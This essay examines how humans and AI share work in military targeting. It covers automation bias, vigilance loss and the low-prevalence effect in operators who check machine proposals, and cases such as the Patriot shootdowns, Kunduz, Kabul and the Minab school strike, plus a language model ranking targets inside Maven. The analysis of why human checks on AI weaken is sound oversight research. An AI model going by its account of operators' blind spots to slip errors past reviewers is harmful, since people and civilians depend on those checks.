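After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted centaur chess, which Scharre later recommended as a model for armies. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at choosing what to ask their programs and which answers to trust. In 2015, Scharre called teams of people and machines the cutting edge of chess competition.

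Chess programs have since become so strong that people can add very little to their play. The best programs are rated above 3,600 on computer rating lists, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but with a gap of 700 points on a single scale, the human would score fewer than two points in 100 games. When the best human player disagrees with such a program about a move, the program is nearly always right.

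Correspondence chess also suggests that humans now add little to chess programs. Players have days for each move and may use programs, and almost all top-level games now end in draws. If human insight still added much, the better players should win more often. Draws could hide a small human contribution, since a player may find a slightly better move without being able to turn it into a win. Even so, the claim that a human-machine team plays the best chess is no longer a good argument for teaming in war.

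Teams of people and chess programs had an advantage only while the people understood something about chess that the programs did not. Everything relevant to the next move is on the board, so a stronger program needs no information from its human partner. But an operator watching the truck may know something that no sensor on the drone can detect. She could lose that advantage if the machine gets access to the same reports, radio calls and local knowledge and learns to use them as well as she does.

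### What separates success from failure

People seem to do better when a machine checks their work than when they check the machine's. Automatic braking and ground-collision avoidance leave a person in control until that person is about to make a fatal mistake. Vara's alert likewise appears only after the radiologist has decided. With partial automation, by contrast, the machine does the continuous work and the driver has to notice its rare failures. However, having the human decide first is not enough. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but still did worse than the model because they rejected too many of its correct answers.

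For targeting, the successful cases suggest an arrangement in which a human orders the strike and the machine can call it off. Debates about autonomous weapons often overlook this option. If the family climbed into the truck after the operator had approved the strike and lost the link, the drone could detect them and break off the attack by itself. This would fix the main weakness of human authorization without letting the machine choose anyone to kill. Like emergency braking, it uses the machine's speed to prevent harm. False alarms would prevent some lawful strikes, so developers would have to test how often the drone broke off for no reason.

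The human's contribution depends on whether they have different and better evidence than the machine. The clinical history helped radiologists because the AI had not used it. By contrast, people using GPT-4 and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study worked from the same text as the model, and chess players and their programs work from the same position. A drone operator therefore needs a source other than the drone's image. At Überlingen the second source, the air traffic controller, had worse information, so an army also has to consider which source is more current.

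Narrow tasks are easier to automate because developers can specify what the machine must detect and how it should respond. A ground-collision avoidance system has to detect whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and if it is, pulling up is almost always the right response. Driverless taxis show that a machine can also handle a broad task well, at least in areas where its developers have tested it extensively. Their success is a serious point in favor of full autonomy because it undermines any general claim that a machine needs a human beside it to be safe. Whether armies could test weapons as thoroughly remains an open question.

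### What does not carry over to targeting

Medicine and driving provide feedback that war often doesn't. A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer, and doctors learn about many missed cancers when the patients fall ill. A car crash is obvious at once. After a strike, the army may see only a burning truck from above, and if nobody can reach the site, it may never find out who was inside. When a person vetoes a strike, the army often learns even less, because it may not find out whether the vehicle it spared was military. PRAIM has the same problem with alerts that radiologists rejected, but follow-up examinations will settle many of those cases within a few years.

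Without feedback, neither the machine nor the operator can learn from mistakes, and no one can calculate whether the operator's vetoes do more good than harm. The driverless taxis have a measured safety record because they have driven millions of miles among people who report crashes. An army has far fewer strikes to learn from and cannot test an unproven weapon in a populated area just to measure its error rate.

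The civilian environments are also more stable than battlefields. Mammography uses standard views and similar equipment everywhere. Even so, researchers had to adjust the threshold of Google's system when it went from past images to live use at 12 British sites, because the incoming data was different. A targeting system has to cope with new terrain, smoke, damaged buildings and equipment that changes during the war. A driverless taxi company can delay expanding into a new city until its cars are ready, but an army may have to fight before its systems are ready.

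In war, an enemy may build decoys, hide ammunition in civilian trucks or imitate the patterns that the software detects. Tumors do not disguise themselves, and other drivers usually want to avoid a collision. Chess players try to mislead each other, but they cannot conceal a piece or break the rules. Because one good decoy can fool both an operator and a machine that rely on the same image, a separate human source may be more valuable in war than in peaceful fields.

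The largest difference is that experts can usually agree afterwards on the correct civilian decision. They can tell whether an aircraft was about to hit a mountain or a king is in checkmate. Chest X-rays are harder to judge because many of the conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues had to use the combined opinion of five specialists as the right answer, and other reasonable definitions gave a different answer in up to 11 percent of cases. With a standard that uncertain, it would be hard to tell a machine that is 95 percent accurate from one that is 90 percent accurate.

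Proportionality judgments, which have no agreed scale, are harder still. If a machine matched the majority of a panel of military lawyers in 95 percent of such cases, that would show that it predicts their opinions well, but not that the lawyers or the machine were right in the disputed cases.

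## Why human checking gets worse as the machine gets better

An operator who checks a machine is useful only if she catches enough of its mistakes. The share she catches depends on how often she sees a mistake, how much practice she has making the decision herself, and how much she trusts the machine. Improving the machine changes all three, mostly in ways that lower that share.

### Bainbridge's ironies

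The problem is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and a person had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who try to eliminate an operator they distrust still leave that operator the tasks they can't think how to automate.

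Suppose an army gives an operator a system that proposes strikes. At first it makes several mistakes a day and she corrects many of them. Then the developers improve it, and her attention drops as she goes for days without seeing a mistake. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring her to fill in a form for each strike may not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

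An operator who only approves the machine's proposals also loses practice. People retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn to judge difficult cases by judging cases and finding out whether they were right. She does little of either, and she knows less about the current situation than someone who has been selecting targets all morning. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

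As the machine improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to spot. Developers fix the failures they can find and reproduce, such as confusing two types of truck at dusk. The failures that remain are more likely to be ones nobody anticipated, or wrong decisions that look just like right ones. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases when she is least prepared for them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

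She also argued that some checking is impossible however well trained the operator is. If an army installs a machine because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no good reason to prefer her own answer when it differs from the machine's. This is a strong argument against asking the operator to repeat the machine's analysis of the same image. It is much weaker if the operator has other information, such as a report that the army has returned the truck to its owner.

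Mica Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) extended Bainbridge's argument to AI. Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, had earlier described an "automation conundrum", in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Machine learning makes this worse because even the developers may not know which features of a scene the system relies on, so the operator can't predict where it will fail. If the developers retrain it, what the operator has learned about its weaknesses may no longer be true.

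People are bad at noticing when they have lost track of a situation, so they often don't know when to compensate by paying more attention. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to their measured awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported that it made them more complacent.

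### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and researchers vary how many images contain one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets that participants missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have also found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

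An operator who checks strikes is searching for the machine's mistakes. At 99 percent accuracy, those mistakes are as rare as the rare targets in Wolfe's experiment. At 99.6 percent, they would be about as rare as cancers in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women.

People can miss a larger share of mistakes and still miss fewer in total if there are fewer mistakes to catch. At Wolfe's miss rates, people who search 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common, but 3 of 10 when they are rare. Similarly, a machine that makes far fewer mistakes can lead to fewer wrongful strikes even if its operator hardly checks it.

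Smaller improvements in accuracy can increase wrongful strikes if they make the operator less careful. If every mistake she misses leads to a wrongful strike, the share of proposals that end in one is (1 − a)(1 − c), where a is again the machine's accuracy and c is the share of its mistakes that she catches. At 95 percent accuracy, the machine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, and an operator who catches 40 percent of them lets 30 through. If accuracy rises to 96 percent but she relaxes and catches only 20 percent, she lets through 32 of the 40 mistakes, which means two more wrongful strikes. If accuracy rises to 99 percent, only ten mistakes get through even if she catches none.

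Part of the low-prevalence effect is that people want more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that studies consistently find this change but disagree about whether people also become worse at telling targets from everything else. An operator who demands more evidence before she objects makes fewer corrections but also fewer harmful overrides. That suits an army that cares only about accuracy, but not one that wants above all to avoid wrongful strikes.

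In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls. The T appeared in half the displays for some participants and in a tenth for others. Following one search in four, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and also raised more false alarms. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the increase in misses when targets were rare, though Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity probably has some effect of its own. Their participants were looking for simple letters on their own computers, so the relative effects of mind wandering and rarity could be different for analysts studying drone footage.

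### Experiments close to targeting

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation with ambiguous images. After each identification, a robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to kill. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed themselves in most of these cases, which cut their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

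The experiment shows that people may not recognize when a machine's advice is worthless, which is a serious problem in a war where they rarely learn whether the advice was right. It doesn't prove that people defer to machines against good evidence, because it can be reasonable to accept a second opinion about an unclear image.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants came from the general public, and the researchers could not randomly assign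 them knowledge of AI. Even so, an army should check that a short introductory course doesn't leave its operators more trusting of AI than before.

Soldiers also have friend-or-foe aids, which send a signal to a possible target and check for a reply from a friendly transponder. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. In a 2009 experiment with 24 participants, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands varied the reliability of such an aid and told half the participants what it was. Those who were told adjusted their reliance more appropriately.

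An operator can't tell from a system's overall reliability which mistakes to expect. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested an automated target-recognition system that produced either many or few false alarms, with the same overall reliability. People who learned the false-alarm rate trusted the system more than people who did not, but they trusted it equally whether the rate was high or low. The false-alarm rate matters for civilians because a false alarm may be a civilian truck that the system marks as military.

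People seem more skeptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. But the study relies on participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and operators may not see a targeting system as a moral adviser. If it labels a truck "military", the operator may take the label as a fact about the image and not notice that it includes a judgment about the truck's legal status.

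### Experts and better AI

Training and experience only partly protect people from following a machine's bad advice. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent correctly when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same cases without any advice.

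*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found that certified screeners followed an automated aid more than novices did, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. The comparison included only 12 certified screeners, and following a good aid is often right, but the result is a reason not to assume that professionals will question an aid more than novices do.

The most direct evidence that a better machine can make a human-machine team worse comes from a field experiment in hiring. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters a higher-quality AI, a lower-quality AI or no AI to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed its recommendations more readily and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

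This is the case in which a small improvement in the machine makes decisions worse. The evidence is a single experiment with recruiters, who may relax sooner than a drone operator because they know that nobody will die. But an army that tests a new version of its targeting software without the operators before buying it could find that the software is more accurate and still get worse decisions when operators use it.

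### Lost practice

There is less evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI. The most discussed case is colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma was 28.4 percent before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it.

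Margondai and colleagues list the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas, and the study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. The study also didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

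Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established example. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills, but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An operator who checks strikes depends on the skills that decline. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, worry about the same loss among staff officers who edit AI-written plans instead of making their own. They quote a division operations officer who said that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create". They offer no measurements, but an army would have trouble seeing such a loss while the software works. The skills of officers who learned the job before the software arrived can mask the loss for years. Bainbridge noted the same effect in plants whose monitors had once been manual operators.

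### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Tornado's descent met the software's criteria, which were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

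The crew had about one minute to decide and little information to check. The Tornado did not answer their electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery and had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. Their training had focused on recognizing threats, not false alarms, and under their doctrine they were expected to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

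On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the battery's headquarters had ordered the crew only to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic-missile attacks in the war. The roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody. The Board found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software,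 displays and training.

Neither shootdown is a clear case of inattention or lost skill. The crew that shot down the Tornado were alert and thought they were about to be hit. Their check failed because they had no good independent evidence, little time and orders to trust the machine. Better machine perception might have prevented both shootdowns, since a Tornado doesn't look much like a missile to a good enough sensor. That is a reason to improve the software, but it doesn't show that removing the crew would have helped. A fully autonomous battery would presumably have fired too, because the software had already misidentified the aircraft.

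### Remedies and their costs

The first remedy is for the operator to judge each case before she sees the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer, though they liked these designs less. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but then changed their minds. Under a stronger rule, if the operator judged a target to be civilian, the strike could not go ahead until somebody else had looked at new evidence.

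To check every proposal independently, a person must fully assess each one and then compare that assessment with the machine's. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Showing evidence instead of a recommendation is less demanding. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match enemy targets with weapons in a simulated command post. Some versions of the software recommended a choice, while another only organized the relevant information. When the software was generally reliable, its errors harmed decisions more if it had recommended a choice. When it was less reliable, its errors harmed decisions with both kinds of help. This suggests that withholding the recommendation becomes more valuable as machines improve.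 But the study was small, and the software also made people faster when it was right.

The extra time depends on how much evidence the operator has to read. Endsley warns that people making decisions in real time can't study complicated explanations, and recommends a display that continuously shows what the system perceives, how confident it is and what it is about to do. But if the software selects the images for that display, it can still leave out an important one.

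Armies could also plant test cases among the real ones. Many countries already do this in airport screening, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards tells the screener which ones were planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a rare T among Ls. Planted targets with feedback made the students better at finding the real ones without causing noticeably more false alarms. The students took about 0.2 seconds longer to report that there was no target, on searches that lasted almost three seconds. The planted cases also increased the number of searches by a fifth.

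Other results are less encouraging. With planted targets in Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds rather than 13.5 to decide that an image was clear. The method was not convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets than having two people read every image. In the second experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

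Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared among the planted cases. An army can plant images of civilian trucks that its software once mistook for military ones, but it can't plant mistakes that nobody has thought of. It must also make sure that approving a planted strike cannot fire a weapon, and that operators don't dismiss a real strike as another test. Planted cases let the army track how many mistakes each operator catches and how many lawful strikes she wrongly stops, which it can rarely learn from real strikes.

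The main evidence for rotating operators comes from the vigilance experiments. European airport rules already require that screeners normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break. A fresh operator is more alert but knows less about what has been happening. If each operator watches for half an hour and needs 15 minutes beforehand to catch up, the army needs 50% more operators. Having operators alternate between checking the machine's targets and selecting targets without it would also preserve their skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible.

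A second human reviewer doubles the human work and may add little. In Wolfe's experiments, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since another study found that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect. The second reviewer is likely to help more if she has a separate source and doesn't know what the first reviewer or the machine decided, since she may otherwise defer to them.

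### Removing the human or redesigning the task

Heller could reasonably cite much of this evidence in support of his position. If a machine is 99.5 percent accurate at recognizing tanks, and the operator sees only its picture and classification, she will probably catch few of its five mistakes in 1,000 decisions. She may still stop some lawful strikes, and she adds a delay. Her presence can also do harm by reassuring commanders who would otherwise demand a better machine, or by shielding them from blame. If a stricter threshold outperforms her in tests, the army has no reason to keep this kind of check for the sake of accuracy.

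But removing the operator does not correct the machine's remaining mistakes. The experiments show that people are bad at rechecking the judgments of a machine that is usually right, not that they are bad at deciding whether an army still uses a truck when they have other sources and enough time. It is therefore usually better to change the operator's job than to remove her. She could make the contextual judgment herself, before she sees any recommendation, while the machine checks for things she has missed. She would then practice the judgment in every case instead of waiting for a rare failure. This takes more of her time than approving proposals, and an army that wants thousands of strikes a week may not accept that.

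Redesign has limits when failures develop within seconds. Bainbridge wrote that a plant with such failures needs a reliable automatic response, because no operator can work out what is happening in time. She added that if engineers can't make the response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

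## Dividing the work across the targeting cycle

An army that redesigns an operator's job has to divide the work of an attack between her and the machine. In 2000, the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The researchers suggested that reliable machines could do most of the gathering and analysis, but that designers should be more cautious about automating decisions when mistakes would have serious consequences.

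Asking whether a weapon is autonomous is therefore too coarse. One drone might search, track and fly by itself but leave the choice of target to a person. A human pilot might steer another drone to a target that software picked. The first drone is more automated, yet a person still decides whom it attacks.

### From finding a target to checking the result

For targets that appear during an operation, the US military divides the targeting cycle into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table shows a division of work that fits most land attacks when a human has time to decide.

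| Step | What perception supplies | What contextual judgment supplies | Typical errors | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find: notice a possible target | Vehicles, people and changes in a scene | What is worth looking for, and what ordinary life in the area looks like | Missing a camouflaged vehicle, or flagging a farmer's truck | Decision support: software searches and people review what it flags |
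| Fix: establish where and what it is | Position, type and appearance in recent images | Whether the enemy still uses it, and whether the records about it are current | Picking the wrong building, or the right one with an outdated purpose | Decision support, plus a source independent of the software |
| Track: keep watching it | Movement, and people arriving or leaving | Whether a change in behavior changes its legal status | Switching to a similar truck, or missing a family | Software tracks and alerts a person to changes |
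| Target: decide whether and how to attack | How many people are nearby and what the buildings are like | Legal status, military value, expected harm, and whether to wait | Drawing the wrong conclusion from a clear picture | A human judges first, then software looks for reasons not to attack |
| Engage: carry out the attack | The aim point, and anyone who has just appeared | Whether the reasons for the attack still hold | Hitting the wrong object, or attacking after the situation has changed | Human authorization, with a weapon that can break off by itself |
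| Assess: find out what happened | Visible damage and casualties | Who the dead were, and why any mistake occurred | Counting civilians as fighters, or never looking | Software compares images, and people who did not plan the strike investigate |

Software is well suited to finding targets because it can search far more footage than people can, and a false alarm does little harm if a later step catches it. It can therefore be useful without being more accurate than an analyst. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer models are probably better, but camouflage remains a problem. The article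 quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage.

The software that finds targets also determines what people look at afterwards. An article in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which commanders see only the options that software selects. If the software flags a truck but not the school bus that uses the same road, an officer may assess the truck carefully without considering the bus.

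Fixing a target requires both a location and an identity, and the drone's image may supply only the location. A second source is most valuable at this step because every later step depends on the result. If the officer who approves the strike sees only a record that labels the truck as military, she can't correct a mistake in that record by assessing proportionality more carefully.

During tracking, software can watch the truck for hours without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and alert the operator when three people climb in. But it may lose the truck under some trees and pick up a similar one on the other side, so the operator should confirm the truck's identity again after any gap in tracking.

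When the task is deciding whether to attack, a system that strikes less reliably might be the more ethical one if it misses opportunities because its designers built in restraint, as Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Part of the decision is about policy rather than law. In British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike could still wreck ceasefire talks in which the target is taking part.

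Once someone has approved the attack, the machine can steer the weapon and watch for reasons to stop. Armies tend to neglect the last step, which is checking the results of the strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, who thinks this check matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. An army that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

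### Kunduz and Kabul

Lewis distinguishes two common causes of civilian casualties. One is misidentification, in which attackers mistake civilians for combatants. The other is a failure to detect civilians near a correctly identified target. Better sensors help attackers detect those civilians. Whether better sensors also reduce misidentification depends on whether the attackers saw badly or misinterpreted what they saw. Official investigations of two American strikes in Afghanistan illustrate the difference.

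On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. In an investigation published the following April, US Central Command found that the crew had meant to attack a Taliban-held building several hundred meters away. The crew had left early without a full briefing, and nobody had loaded the list of protected sites into the aircraft's systems. The aircraft's data link had also failed, so it could not transmit video.

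The crew had moved the aircraft farther away because they thought someone had fired a missile at it. From there, the targeting system placed the coordinates they had received in an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the description from the ground and chose the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the list of protected sites but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

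The crew could see the building but didn't know it was a hospital. They made their mistake while fixing the target, and the information that could have corrected it already existed. A program that compares coordinates with a list would have found the match without analyzing an image. Better machine perception might also have helped, for instance by detecting that the sensor was aimed at a different building from the one at the coordinates, but only if the crew had believed the warning.

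An American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport. Analysts had followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because intelligence suggested that the next attackers might use one. The driver worked for an aid organization. The analysts thought a computer bag might be a bomb and mistook water containers for explosives.

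The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in execution and poor communication. The analysts saw the car, the bag and the containers well enough, but interpreted them to fit what they expected. He also found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. Nobody in the strike cell noticed, and he thought the child was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for one.

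In the Kabul strike, therefore, the team made a wrong inference and also failed to detect the child. Software that recognized the containers would have added little, because the team needed to know what was in them. Software that detected the child could have prompted the team to stop, even if they still believed the car carried a bomb. But they might have fired anyway, fearing that the bomb would kill many more people at the airport.

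### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not published the findings of its internal investigation by late November. Much of the public account of the causes comes from unnamed officials who described that investigation to journalists, so it is less certain than the findings on Kunduz and Kabul.

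The best-supported cause is old data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that it had separate entrances by early 2016, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The US record still listed the site as a Guard facility.

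One American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The article also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The soccer pitch was there in 2018, so even an image that old would probably have shown a school to someone checking what the building was now.

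Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why those people expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

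In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. The later accounts don't necessarily contradict this, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended if they assume it performs a check that nobody built. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

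Several human checks were, or may have been, missing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. These teams did not review the site, partly because planners decided not to involve them. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts about the target. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

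United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Minab strike doesn't clearly favor either autonomous weapons or assisted humans. People with access to advanced software made the decisions, and the school was still hit. But an autonomous missile with the same database and coordinates would have hit it too, unless its designers had given it a way to recognize a playground and a rule to break off the attack.

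### How much harm could better perception prevent?

These three strikes show why it is hard to estimate what share of civilian harm better perception could prevent. They are not a representative sample, and journalists and investigators study the worst mistakes most closely. At Kunduz, simply checking the target against a list might have been enough. At Kabul, detecting the child might have helped, but the central mistake was a wrong inference. At Minab, software that compared a recent image with the database could have flagged the contradiction if it had been instructed to look for one.

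The estimate that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan does not answer the question either, because it doesn't separate poor vision from poor inference. Suppose a war kills 100 civilians by mistake. Of these, 50 die because the attackers misidentified them, 30 because nobody detected them near a real target, and 20 from other causes, such as weapons that miss. Suppose also that better perception would save 20 of the 30 undetected civilians. If it would also save 40 of the 50 misidentified civilians, it would prevent 60 deaths in total. If most of the misidentifications were errors of inference, like the one in Kabul, and better perception would save only 10 of the 50, it would prevent 30.

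Perception prevents a lot of harm in both cases, which is a strong argument for better sensors. But AI-assisted humans would get most of the benefit that autonomous weapons would.

Whether armies get this benefit depends on what they ask their software to detect. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask developers for them. After Minab, Palantir built a function into Maven that rechecks the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't judge how well the function works without knowing how many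 mistakes it missed and how many lawful targets it wrongly flagged.

### General-purpose AI in targeting staffs

Unlike vision software, a large language model can read a note saying that a naval building has become a school, and it could compare the note with the database, recent images and a public map. The division between machine perception and human contextual judgment may therefore not last. The war against Iran is the first in which the US military reportedly used such a model at scale to select targets. The model was Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven.

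Accounts of what it did differ. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and War on the Rocks writes that Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and prioritize targets. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters for the division of work because an analyst given a point of interest must still establish whether it is a target at all, whereas a ranked list of targets already includes a judgment about how much each one matters.

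Other evidence suggests that software did some of this ranking. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff in past wars spent hours preparing target lists, which included assessing how well each target served the operation's goals. Maven condensed much of this work into minutes. Maven combines many tools, so these reports don't show which parts Claude performed.

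Assessing a target's military value takes contextual judgment, and this evidence suggests that machines have begun to do some of it, at least as proposals. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Even so, they may be in a weak position. An officer who receives a ranked target with a suggested weapon is checking the machine's contextual judgment instead of making her own, and people do this kind of checking badly.

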